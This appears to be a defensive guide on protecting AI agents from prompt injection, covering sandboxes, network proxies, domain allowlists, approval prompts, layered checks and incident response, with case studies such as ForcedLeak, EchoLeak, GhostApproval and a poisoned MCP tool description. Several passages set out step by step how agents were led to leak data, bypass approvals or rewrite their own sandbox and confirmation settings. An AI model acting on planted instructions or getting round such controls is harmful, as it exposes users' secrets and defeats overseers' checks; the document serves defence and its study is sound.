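Fixed rules can apply whether a person or a second model approves actions. In Claude Code, neither the classifier nor the user's messages can override a rule that forbids an action. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, turning on Auto-review in Codex changes the reviewer but grants no extra permissions, and the sandbox settings stay the same.

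Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin in a certain way will miss the same operation written differently. Limits on the agent's own account apply however the command is written.

The software company could combine these approaches by keeping the access key out of the assistant's reach, letting a classifier judge ordinary commands and requiring a person's approval for changes to its live systems, as Anthropic still recommends for high-stakes changes. If the approval prompt shows only the name of the package in ticket 4127, the programmer has little information to judge it by. The assistant could be allowed to install packages from a list the company has already reviewed, with only new ones sent to a person who has enough time to examine them.

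Willison would rather find a practical way to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. A mistaken approval would then do much less damage, whether a person or a model gave it.

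## Limiting the addresses an agent can reach

If the coding assistant opens the file with the access key, the key is still inside the company. To steal it, the attacker has to make the assistant send it outside. The company can give the assistant a domain allowlist, which lists the internet domains (such as example.com) it may contact, and block requests to all others.

### Reading and sending

A domain allowlist can limit what an agent reads or where it sends data. Limiting what it reads reduces its exposure to planted text, and limiting where it sends data reduces exfiltration even after an injection has worked. Reading and sending may need different lists. For example, a company's own error log is a safe place for its agent to send data, but the log may contain text that customers typed, which could include an injection. A public forum is useful for looking up an error message, but anyone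 can read what the agent posts there.

On the web, reading is hard to separate from sending data, because an agent has to send a request to read a page. The request includes the page's full address, or URL, which can have extra text after the site's name. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the URLs that visitors request. An attacker can try to make an agent request a URL that contains private data, perhaps by loading an image. The user may not notice the request, and the attacker can then read the data in the log.

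Microsoft lists other routes. An agent can show the user a link that leaks data when clicked, or write to a public code repository.

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* explains that users can restrict Codex cloud tasks to the request methods meant for reading (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS). This blocks ordinary uploads, but a request can still send data out in its URL.

An agent limited to stored copies of web pages can read them without contacting the live sites. ChatGPT's optional Lockdown Mode limits browsing to cached content, so OpenAI can promise that browsing sends no live requests outside the network it controls. The owner of a hostile site therefore can't collect leaked data from the site's request logs. A cached page may still contain a planted instruction, and Lockdown Mode does not stop it from affecting the answer.

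### How a proxy checks a request

An agent that has followed a planted instruction can't be trusted to check its own destinations, so another program has to do it. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code does this when its sandbox is on:

1. The operating system cuts off a command's direct route to the network. The command can connect only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic.
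2. The proxy compares the requested hostname with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty.
3. If the hostname is on the allowed list, the proxy looks up the numerical address behind it. It normally refuses a name that leads only to the user's own machine or to certain other local addresses.
4. If the site answers with a redirect to another host, the command has to open a new connection, and the proxy checks that hostname too.
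5. If a hostname is on neither list, the command waits for a decision. With the strict setting on, the proxy refuses it immediately.

The user can allow a new host for one session or permanently. In auto mode, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command. Only that command can reach an approved host, and only while it runs. If the user has switched off permission checks, the proxy lets commands reach unlisted hosts unless the strict setting or an administrator's lock is on.

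The sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows separate permission rules, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access. Claude may also ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox. A company that relies on the proxy should disable these retries and configure Claude Code not to start when the sandbox is unavailable. It can cover the other tools by running all of Claude Code in a container with its own network limits.

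Codex starts with no network access. In its cloud version, setup scripts can use the internet to install software, and the agent then works offline unless the user has enabled access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* adds that passwords and keys configured for a cloud task are available only during setup, so the agent does not have them when it reads a hostile ticket.

On a user's own machine, if Codex's network access is turned on but its proxy is not, commands have unrestricted access to the network. With the proxy on, a rule that denies a domain always overrides one that allows it. Codex also blocks domain names that resolve to private addresses, but a domain's owner may be able to change the address a name resolves to between the check and the connection. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises anyone who expects such an attack to add controls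 at a lower level of the network.

GitHub's Copilot coding agent works in a similar way. When its firewall blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the proposed code change, listing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. GitHub cautions that sophisticated attacks may get around the firewall.

| | Claude Code | Codex in the cloud | Copilot coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off; when on, no domains allowed | No internet access while the agent works | Firewall on, with a recommended list |
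| Response to an unlisted address | Asks for a decision, or refuses in strict mode | Refuses | Refuses and reports it |
| What a rule can specify | Domain and port | Domain and request method | Domain, or one part of a site |
| Outside the check | Built-in web tools, MCP servers | Setup scripts | MCP servers, setup steps |

Encryption limits what a proxy can check. Claude Code's proxy normally relies on the hostname the command supplies and can't read the encrypted request. Anthropic warns that a malicious program could name a permitted host while reaching a different one. A company that needs a stronger guarantee can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

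A proxy that decrypts traffic can also protect a password or key that a command needs. Claude Code can give the command a placeholder and have the proxy replace it with the real value only in requests to chosen hosts. If an injection makes the command send the password or key anywhere else, the attacker receives only the placeholder. On Macs, Claude Code can do this only for values in environment variables. If the value is in a file, Claude Code blocks the command from reading that file.

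### Why a trusted domain is not a trusted recipient

An allowlist limits which domains an agent can reach, but an attacker may be able to read what the agent sends to an allowed domain. For example, an assistant that handles a company's support tickets must have the ticket system on its allowlist, even though its reply to a ticket could reveal a secret key to an attacker who can read that ticket.

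An attacker can receive stolen data through any allowed service where strangers can open accounts. OpenAI's preset list for Codex cloud tasks has 71 domains that programmers commonly need, including github.com. A request to GitHub might download a package or post a secret to the attacker's project. Anthropic warns that allowing a domain as broad as github.com can create a path for exfiltration.

Restricting the assistant to read-only HTTP methods helps, since an ordinary GitHub user can't read the site's server logs. It helps less on hosting services where customers run their own servers under the provider's domain and keep their own logs. The company could also allow only its own section of a site, as Copilot's firewall permits. A proxy that can read only the hostname can't enforce this rule, because the rest of the address is encrypted.

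Redirects can bypass the restriction when a program checks only the first address. Many legitimate sites have links that forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted domain and end at the attacker's. Checking each new address prevents this, provided the agent's own machine makes the second request.

Even the user's own inbox can be an unsafe destination. Willison (2026) describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which let agents email the user without approval. When the user viewed such a message, its images could leak data to an attacker.

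### An expired domain on Salesforce's list

Domains, like code repositories, can change owner. This led to ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents that work with customer records. Noma Security reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and published it that September.

The attack began with a form for prospective customers on a company's public website. According to The Hacker News (2025), an attacker could put instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process the entry, the agent would also follow the attacker's instructions to look up sensitive sales records and send them out through an image request.

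Salesforce's Content Security Policy, which lists the domains a page may load material from, should have blocked an image from an unknown site. But one domain on the list had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. Noma told Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, that exfiltration "would have been impossible" without a way around the policy.

The list was reliable only if each domain on it still belonged to its original owner. Salesforce took back the expired domain and began checking the addresses in its agents' output against a list of trusted URLs. This protects data after an injection has succeeded, but a domain on the new list could also expire, so someone has to check regularly who owns each listed domain and delete unused entries.

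OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) reports that, after the repair, Capsule Security found further flaws that allowed injection through public forms in Salesforce's Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Both companies released patches.

### A forwarding service on Microsoft's list

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and company files. The research group Aim Labs discovered it in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how an attacker could steal data by sending an employee one email, without the employee clicking anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the email's instructions. Its answer would then contain an image whose address included private data, and the employee's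 program would load the image automatically.

The attack got past three defences. A classifier missed the email because it read like ordinary business correspondence. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers did not recognise every way of writing one. A Content Security Policy blocked images from unlisted domains, but it allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. The program sent the data to this service, which passed it on to the attacker.

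The mistake was to assume that a request to a Microsoft domain would go no further. Checking for redirects would not have revealed the forwarding, because the employee's program contacted only the permitted domain. Anyone who maintains an allowlist therefore has to check whether any listed domain forwards requests to addresses the sender chooses.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers did not have to act. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that Microsoft also began removing some kinds of links and images from outside content. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's input in certain situations, so Copilot's answers may lack useful information from those messages.

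Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a product in use. Leaking data through images is an older technique, though. The security researcher Johann Rehberger writes in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* that he reported it to OpenAI and Microsoft in 2023. Microsoft responded that May with a Content Security Policy that generally kept Bing Chat from loading images.

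### OpenAI's index of public addresses

OpenAI decided that a list of trusted sites would not be enough for ChatGPT. Redirects can defeat such a list, and people visit far more sites than anyone could put on it. The company instead checks whether the exact URL was already public, using a system it calls Safe Url:

1. A crawler, which is a program that explores the web as a search engine does, records the URLs it finds on public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
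2. When the agent is about to fetch a URL automatically, a program looks for that exact URL in the crawler's index.
3. If the URL is there, the agent can load it.
4. If not, the program either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may include information from the conversation. The user can then decide whether to open it.

If an injection makes ChatGPT add the user's home address to the end of a URL, the crawler is very unlikely to have encountered that URL, so ChatGPT will not load it automatically. The same applies if the URL begins with a trusted site and redirects elsewhere, because the program compares the whole URL.

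OpenAI says Safe Url is meant only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URLs it fetches. OpenAI does not promise that a page's content is trustworthy, that the page contains no harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to manipulate the user. A well-known public page with an injection on it passes the check. OpenAI also uses Safe Url for pages and bookmarks the agent opens in its Atlas browser, and for searches and page visits in its Deep Research tool.

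OpenAI's technical paper and Rehberger both describe a gap in the guarantee. An agent can reveal information by choosing which public URL to open, even if every URL is in the index. A choice among *k* pages can reveal up to log₂ *k* bits, or about 10 bits for 1,000 pages. An attacker could piece together a short secret from several visits, though the pages would have to be in the index beforehand. Rehberger suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same URL twice in a session, or storing the first response for a few minutes. Either measure would slow the leak but not prevent it.

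He considers Safe Url a significant improvement but doubts that every OpenAI product will use it consistently. OpenAI added an earlier version of the check in December 2023 but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps.

Anthropic had a similar rule for its Claude chat assistant, whose web-fetching tool could open only exact URLs that the user had typed or a search had returned. Willison (2026) admired the design but reported in July that Ayush Paul had found a flaw. The tool, however, could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul's site created links for Claude to choose from, and the links it chose revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic had in effect assumed that following a link on a page could not send out private data.

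Paul's attack used the same principle as the gap in Safe Url, but it was easier to carry out because no crawler had to find the links first. Anthropic said it already knew about the problem, and it stopped the tool from opening links found in fetched pages. Claude can now open a useful link it finds on a page only if the user enters the link or a search returns it.

### Chrome's separate lists for reading and acting

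A browser agent can reach sites where the user is signed in, such as a bank or an email account. Browsers normally keep one site's code from reading another site's data, but an agent that moves between sites could carry the data across. Parker describes Chrome's defence, Agent Origin Sets, which limit the agent to sites relevant to its task. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, hostname and port.

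The design keeps two sets of origins for each session. The agent can only read from read-only origins, but it can also click and type on read-writable ones. If a page contains a frame from any other origin, such as an advertisement, Chrome does not show it to the model. This reduces leaks of private data as well as exposure to planted text.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The agent can be limited to reading the recipe site and reading and writing on the shop's site, with all other sites blocked. An instruction hidden in the recipe may still affect what the agent puts in the basket, but it can't make the agent read the user's bank account or type into a stranger's website.

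The planning model can propose a new origin but can't add it. A separate gating function, which isn't exposed to untrusted web content, decides whether the origin is relevant. A variant of the User Alignment Critic makes this decision when the planner tries to open a new site, and it also checks when a page tries to move the browser to a new origin by itself. If the model wrote the URL, a fixed rule allows only known, public URLs, much like OpenAI's check. Chrome also classifies calls to other tools as reads or writes and checks that they suit the task.

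The design combines deterministic and probabilistic controls. Chrome can reliably enforce the set of permitted sites, but a model may put the wrong site in it. A permitted site can also contain text from strangers, such as shop reviews, and may have a form through which the agent could send those strangers a message.

The first version was also less strict than the full design. When Parker described it in December 2025, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set, which limited where the agent could act, and did not yet keep a separate list of what the agent could read. Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tightening them.

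### Blocked tasks, warnings and upkeep

Strict limits remove features that people want. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting of that name disables ChatGPT's Deep Research and agent mode, prevents it from downloading files for analysis and may leave search results out of date. OpenAI does not recommend it for everyone and lets users turn it off for a single chat. The company does not guarantee that the setting stops data from leaking, partly because some connected apps may remain available. Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex's network access, so a company that uses both products has to configure Codex separately.

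Claude Code's sandbox also blocks harmless work by most database programs, which can't connect even to a permitted host because they don't use the proxy. Users can exempt particular commands, but an exempt command runs with the user's full access and can reach any address. If Claude can edit an exempt script, an injection could get Claude to change it so that it contacts an address outside the allowlist.

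OpenAI argues that asking users about every unfamiliar address would raise frequent false alarms and teach them to click through warnings, as people do with other approval prompts. Checking addresses against its index should produce fewer warnings than checking them against a short list of trusted sites, but a legitimate link to a private document will still trigger one because the crawler has never encountered it.

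Someone also has to maintain the lists. OpenAI admits that finding the right domains for Codex may take trial and error, so it supplies the preset list. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reports that Salesforce customers' administrators had to list every domain their agents needed or risk disruption. Permitting a domain for an agent also permits it everywhere else in the customer's Salesforce system. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a newer product that removes URLs from the agent's output until an administrator has added each outside source.

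Records of blocked requests make it easier to adjust network rules. OpenAI (2026) lets its staff's Codex agents contact expected destinations but requires approval for unfamiliar ones. It blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text, and limits web searches to cached results. It uses logs to see how often the network rules block a request or prompt for approval, and adjusts the rules accordingly.

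The hypothetical software company could start by letting the assistant reach only the ticket system and a private server with copies of packages the company has reviewed. The assistant would then not need to contact the public package sites, and programmers could look up error messages through a cached search. The key could still leak through the ticket system, so the company would still have to keep it away from the assistant. Someone would have to copy each new package to the private server before the assistant could install it, which could delay urgent security updates.

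## How the layers depend on one another

Suppose the software company has put most of these defences in place. Someone has reviewed and pinned the third-party skill. A filter scans incoming tickets, and the developer of the model has trained it to resist injections. A program enforces the policy for ticket 4127. Tests run in a sandbox that contains no keys, a programmer has to approve new packages, and a proxy lets the coding assistant contact only the ticket system and the company's package server. Any one attack still meets only some of these defences, depending on where it starts and what the attacker wants.

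### A ticket and a skill meet different defences

The original ticket contains an instruction to send an access key to an outside address. Nobody reviewed or pinned the ticket, so the filter and the trained model are the first defences against the instruction. If both fail, the policy blocks the assistant from opening the key file. If the assistant got the key some other way, the proxy would still block it from contacting the attacker's address.

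Fewer of the company's defences can stop a ticket that asks for source code in the reply. The policy and the proxy both permit that reply, and no step requires approval, so only the filter and the model can prevent the theft.

A malicious skill has to pass the review that the ticket bypassed. Once someone has approved it, the filter and the model are unlikely to stop it, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. The skill is also available in every task, while a ticket can affect the assistant only when the assistant reads it.

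| Defence | Ticket that asks for the key | Ticket that asks for source code | Malicious skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of add-ons | Not involved | Not involved | May find the instruction |
| Hash check | Not involved | Not involved | Catches a later change, but not a mistaken approval |
| Filter and model training | May stop it | May stop it | Little help |
| Fixed plan, if the company used one | Blocks the extra steps | Permits the reply, whatever it contains | The skill can shape the plan |
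| Policy on tool calls | Refuses to open the key file | Permits every step | Refuses the same calls as for a ticket |
| Sandbox | Keeps the key away from tests | The code has to be available | Limits the skill's scripts if they run inside it |
| Approval | Not requested | Not requested | Requested only for new packages |
| Address limits | Block the attacker's address | Permit the ticket system | Block unlisted addresses |

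Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which the agent takes only permitted steps. A finance team's agent uses an outside MCP server to check suppliers' bank details. One of the server's developers adds an instruction to a tool's description, telling the agent to attach a summary of the last 30 unpaid invoices to each check. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the summary along with the bank details, and the analyst gets a plausible answer.

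The address limits would not have helped here, because the company had already approved the server. Pinning the tool's description would have revealed the change, and checking the contents of outgoing calls could have detected the invoices. Microsoft says attackers used such techniques against companies' agents in 2026 but does not identify a victim.

### How often two checks both fail

Suppose a filter misses 5% of all injections and the model follows 20% of all injections. If their errors are independent, 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, of attacks get past both. In general, the share that gets past both is the filter's miss rate multiplied by the share of missed attacks that the model follows. That second share could be well above 20%, because a message that reads like ordinary office correspondence is hard for both the filter and the model to recognise as an attack.

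| Share of the filter's misses that the model follows | Attacks that succeed | Chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 1% | 63% |
| 60% | 3% | 95% |
| 100% (the same attacks fool both) | 5% | 99% |

The joint rate can't exceed 5%, because the filter stops the other 95% of attacks. It could be below 1% if the model were especially good at resisting the attacks that the filter misses. A third independent check that misses 20% of attacks would reduce the 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of a success in 100 attempts to 18%. A third check that missed the same attacks as the other two would not reduce either figure.

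An attacker can push the joint rate towards its upper limit by revising an injection until it passes the filter and keeping only the versions that also succeed against the model. Multiplying the two error rates from separate tests would then greatly underestimate the joint rate.

Repeated attempts are not independent either. The older Shade attacker, tested against Claude Fable 5.1 with the model's injection probes on, succeeded at least once in 18 of 40 coding scenarios. If the attempts had been independent, each with the average success rate, it would have succeeded at least once in about 39. In some scenarios every attempt failed, and in others several succeeded, so the average rate is a poor guide to the risk in any particular scenario.

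A fixed rule, such as the one against opening the key file, has a miss rate of zero for the actions it forbids if it has no gaps and the program enforces it correctly. The attacker then gains nothing by trying repeatedly. A 2% chance that the rule contains a mistake is different from a 2% miss rate, because every attempt fails unless there is a mistake, and an attacker who finds one can use it every time.

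The risk from permitted actions, such as a reply that contains source code, still depends on the filter and the model.

### Shared points of failure

Two checks are likely to fail together when they rely on the same model, information or assumption. An agent that accepts a forged approval in an email may well accept it again when asked to check its own decision. Xiang and colleagues report that security researchers generally agree that one language model is an unreliable guard for another, because an injection can manipulate the guard too.

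A checker from another developer may help less than expected, because attacks that worked on the most resistant model in the Gray Swan contest often worked on the others too. Giving the checker different information probably helps more. For example, Claude Code's classifier and Chrome's User Alignment Critic both check an action without access to the outside text that may have prompted it.

Xiang and colleagues criticise AgentArmor, a defence that tracks where data came from, because the language model that does the tracking reads the raw outside text. An attacker who misleads that model can cause AgentArmor's access rules to be applied to false information, even if the rules are sound. Another defence, DRIFT, removes the raw text before its judge decides, but Xiang and colleagues think attackers may still be able to mislead the judge by influencing the agent's earlier steps.

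People and models can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. They would have refused about 16 if their errors had been independent of auto mode's.

The harness can be a more serious shared point of failure than the model. In many coding agents, one program applies the permission rules, displays the approval prompts and decides which commands run in the sandbox. A flaw in that program can disable all three defences.

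### What each control relies on

Every rule needs a program to enforce it, and that program usually reads its settings from a file. Planted text once led GitHub Copilot to change such a file so that commands no longer needed confirmation. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) reports similar cases described by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, in which an agent's output redefined the limits of its sandbox. Fogel also said some allowlists had made attacks easier because they already permitted the commands the attacker needed.

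The policy for ticket 4127 lets the assistant edit only source code and tests, but this rule protects the settings file only if the tests run in a sandbox. Outside a sandbox, an edited test could change that file, and through it both the policy and the approval prompts.

The sandbox in turn depends on programs outside it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes escapes that can happen when a component outside the sandbox reads what the agent has written. An agent that can't run a forbidden command itself can still write the command into a project file. If a build tool on the programmer's machine then runs whatever that file contains, the sandbox has not prevented the attack. Programs outside the sandbox therefore have to treat the agent's files as untrusted.

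Approval works only if the approval prompt accurately describes the action. *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz found a way to bypass approval using symlinks, which are file names that lead to another file. A person or program that checks only the name can approve a change that appears to affect a harmless file but will affect a different one. To prevent this, the harness has to find the real destination before it requests approval, and then write only to that destination.

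Wiz reported GhostApproval to all six vendors. Amazon, Cursor and Google rated it critical or high-severity and fixed it, according to ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools*. There was no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

Other controls also rely on something outside their own rules. A pin depends on the agent checking what it installed, as AIR showed with Plugin4Shell. Chrome's site limits depend partly on a model choosing the right sites.

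### Failures in automated build systems

A build system tests and releases software automatically, for instance whenever a programmer changes the code. Some projects now run an agent there to sort issues, the problem reports that anyone can file on GitHub. The agent reads strangers' text on a machine that often holds credentials for publishing the software, and it acts without human approval.

Microsoft (2026) began studying this arrangement after finding injection attempts in public repositories. In one copy of a large documentation project, a planted feature request led an agent to propose adding malicious code to a page. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on the copy. The code would have reached the site's visitors only if a person or another automated step had accepted the change.

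Microsoft found a gap in Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in GitHub's build system. The Action could run shell commands in a sandbox with secrets removed, but its file-reading tool ran outside that sandbox and could reach an API key. Microsoft reported the gap on 29 April 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in a version released on 5 May.

In Microsoft's test, the key also got past GitHub's scanner for leaked credentials and the model's safeguards against revealing secrets. Although these seemed to be separate layers, both relied on recognising the key by its usual form, so disguising it defeated both.

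Elad Meged of Novee Security presented a broader set of failures at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He had tested Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories, with default settings. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, explains that in each case one part of the product marked something as safe, and a later part used it with more power than that decision had allowed for.

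| Agent | What the product treated as safe | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Part of a command that looked like plain text | Another program treated it as the name of a program to run | Several patches, each followed by a new finding until the third |
| Gemini CLI | A working folder in an automated run | The agent loaded settings that an outsider could have written | The user now has to trust the folder explicitly |
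| Codex | An instruction file in a shared workspace | A run with more permissions obeyed text from an earlier run | Separate, isolated jobs |

Public records support parts of this account. OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, describes one of the problems in Claude Code. Its web-fetching tool was pre-approved to access all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish AI models, so the approval covered pages that attackers controlled. Anthropic fixed this in version 2.1.163.

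Google's advisory, published in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security and describes a second flaw in Gemini CLI. When users turned on automatic approval, the program ignored their detailed limits on tools, so an allowlist correctly written to permit one harmless command could permit any command.

Google gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10 and fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. After the fix, automated jobs that relied on the old behaviour may fail without an obvious error until someone updates their settings.

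Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, notes that OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the instruction file as untrusted input. Other organisations with similar systems may still be exposed if they let two runs share a workspace. Meged advises companies to find everything an agent's software labels as safe or pre-approved and check how later components use it.

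A better-trained model might have ignored the particular instructions in these tests, but the gaps in the defences behind it would have remained, and the next injection that the model followed could have exploited them.

### Tests that switch a layer on or off

One way to measure what a layer adds is to run the same attacks with and without it. AgentSys and FIDES were both tested this way by their developers, and in each case most of the reduction in successful attacks came from keeping untrusted text away from the main model. The later checks stopped most of the remaining attacks in AgentSys and all of them in FIDES.

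A layer can also look useless when the one before it has already stopped the attacks, as in Trajectory Labs' test of auto mode. Measuring the second layer would have required attacks known to get past the first.

Each of these experiments covers a few layers inside one product. None tests add-on review, filtering, action rules, approval and address limits together, so they don't provide a success rate for the software company's whole system. Xiang and colleagues also point out that the main benchmarks use fixed attacks, so even testing the whole system on those benchmarks would reveal little about how well it resists an attacker who adapts.

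### Microsoft's combination and official guidance

Microsoft protects its own products by combining measures that prevent injections, such as spotlighting, with detection and limits on the damage. Administrators can label sensitive files to control what Copilot may use, and the security team sees alerts from the Prompt Shields detector alongside other security alerts. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it. Microsoft prefers fixed rules and uses probabilistic checks where fixed rules are not possible.

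Microsoft's *Designing Secure Autonomous AI Agents with Defense in Depth* divides the defences into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the application, and the way the product explains itself to users. Microsoft considers the application the decisive layer because it is the only one an agent's builder fully controls. It recommends building several narrow agents instead of one with many tools, starting each with no permissions, and giving each its own identity.

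It also advises writing the conditions for human review into code. If the model decides when review is needed, an injection that deceives it can also cause it to skip the review. Claude Code's auto mode leaves much more of this decision to a model, although users can add fixed rules that always require approval.

Microsoft's approach is safer for the actions it covers, but its fixed condition also applies to harmless cases, so the agent asks the user for confirmation more often. Microsoft suggests that data labels of the kind FIDES uses could partly remedy this. If the labels show that an action involves only trusted data, the agent may not need to ask. When it does ask, it can show the user which data came from an untrusted source and who would receive it.

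In its account of the finance agent, Microsoft places controls at four points: the choice of tool servers, their descriptions, the agent's actions, and the logs that connect these events. It classifies the attack under tool misuse and supply chain weaknesses, two of the risks in the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP, a community project on software security, published in December 2025. Microsoft recommends its own product for nearly every control, so the plan is partly an advertisement, but companies can apply the same measures with other software.

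Government advice puts more emphasis on whether to use an agent at all. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted program that a less privileged person can trick into using its powers on their behalf. The NCSC argues that developers can't fully fix this and should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. It suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk.

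Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that the NCSC's recommended steps follow ETSI TS 104 223, a standard for the basic security of AI systems. Security Boulevard's *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead* (2025) lists measures that fit this advice, including access controls outside the model and continuous monitoring. These measures closely resemble Microsoft's recommendations.

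On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with the US National Security Agency and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn against giving agents broad or unrestricted access and advise organisations to start with low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive data. The software company could follow this advice by first having the assistant draft replies for a programmer to send, and later letting it answer customers itself.

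In its advice on build systems, Microsoft applies the Rule of Two by telling companies never to combine all three abilities in one automated workflow. Fogel, who contributes to OWASP, says in a talk that the rule helps limit damage, but that researchers have already shown attacks that work with only two of the abilities. The poisoned hotel recommendation that got past ROPE is a simple example, since producing a false answer requires neither access to private data nor a way to message an outsider.

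### Detecting an attack and recovering from it

Damage that an agent does within its permissions is hard to notice. Microsoft (2026) gives this as a reason to inspect an agent's actions both during development and while it runs. In the finance example, each call looked normal, but a monitoring program could have detected that the calls to the invoice server had grown or contained a new field. The program would need a record of the agent's usual behaviour for comparison. A legitimate change in the team's work could also trigger an alarm, so someone has to investigate the alarms.

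Fogel argues that monitoring has to work at the agent's speed, because an attack can unfold in minutes or hours, and that it must be able to stop the agent automatically. An automatic stop may still come too late to protect a secret, since a single request is enough to send an access key, but it can prevent further theft or the deletion of files.

The company's logs should show which agent made each call, what it sent, which rule or person approved it and which version of each add-on was in use. Agents must not be able to edit the logs, or an injection could lead them to remove the evidence. The company also has to limit access to the logs, because build logs can expose secrets that an agent prints.

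If the company discovers that the ticket attack worked, it should immediately stop the assistant and revoke the access key. It should then replace every other credential the assistant could have read, unless the logs reliably rule out a leak. Deleting the ticket or removing a malicious skill would not disable a stolen key, which the attacker could use to get back in without the assistant.

Preparation makes it much easier to respond to a stolen key. Microsoft recommends a separate key for each workflow and environment, with only the permissions that workflow needs. The company can then revoke one key without stopping all its other software, a disruption that might otherwise make staff hesitate. The service that issued the key can also monitor for use from new addresses, sudden increases in traffic or requests the workflow has never made. Credentials that expire quickly limit the damage if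 nobody notices the theft.

To remove a malicious skill, a company has to find it on every programmer's machine and in its own catalogue, since a marketplace can't delete those copies. The company should block the skill's hash so that nobody reinstalls the same version, and check for copies under other names. It also has to look for whatever the skill left behind, such as altered settings, new scripts or changes to the source code.

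Some agents keep a memory of earlier conversations, and that memory needs the same inspection. Microsoft (2026) warns that an attacker can plant a memory that affects an agent's reasoning after the original conversation is gone. An assistant could therefore follow part of a ticket's instructions weeks after the company deleted the ticket. If the company knows when the attack began, it can delete the memories created since then, though this also removes some useful ones, or it can restore an earlier copy.

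Underhill advises organisations to test their response plans. The software company could plant a harmless instruction in a practice ticket, together with a fake key that triggers an alert when used. Staff would then learn how long they take to notice the alert, identify the ticket and revoke the key.
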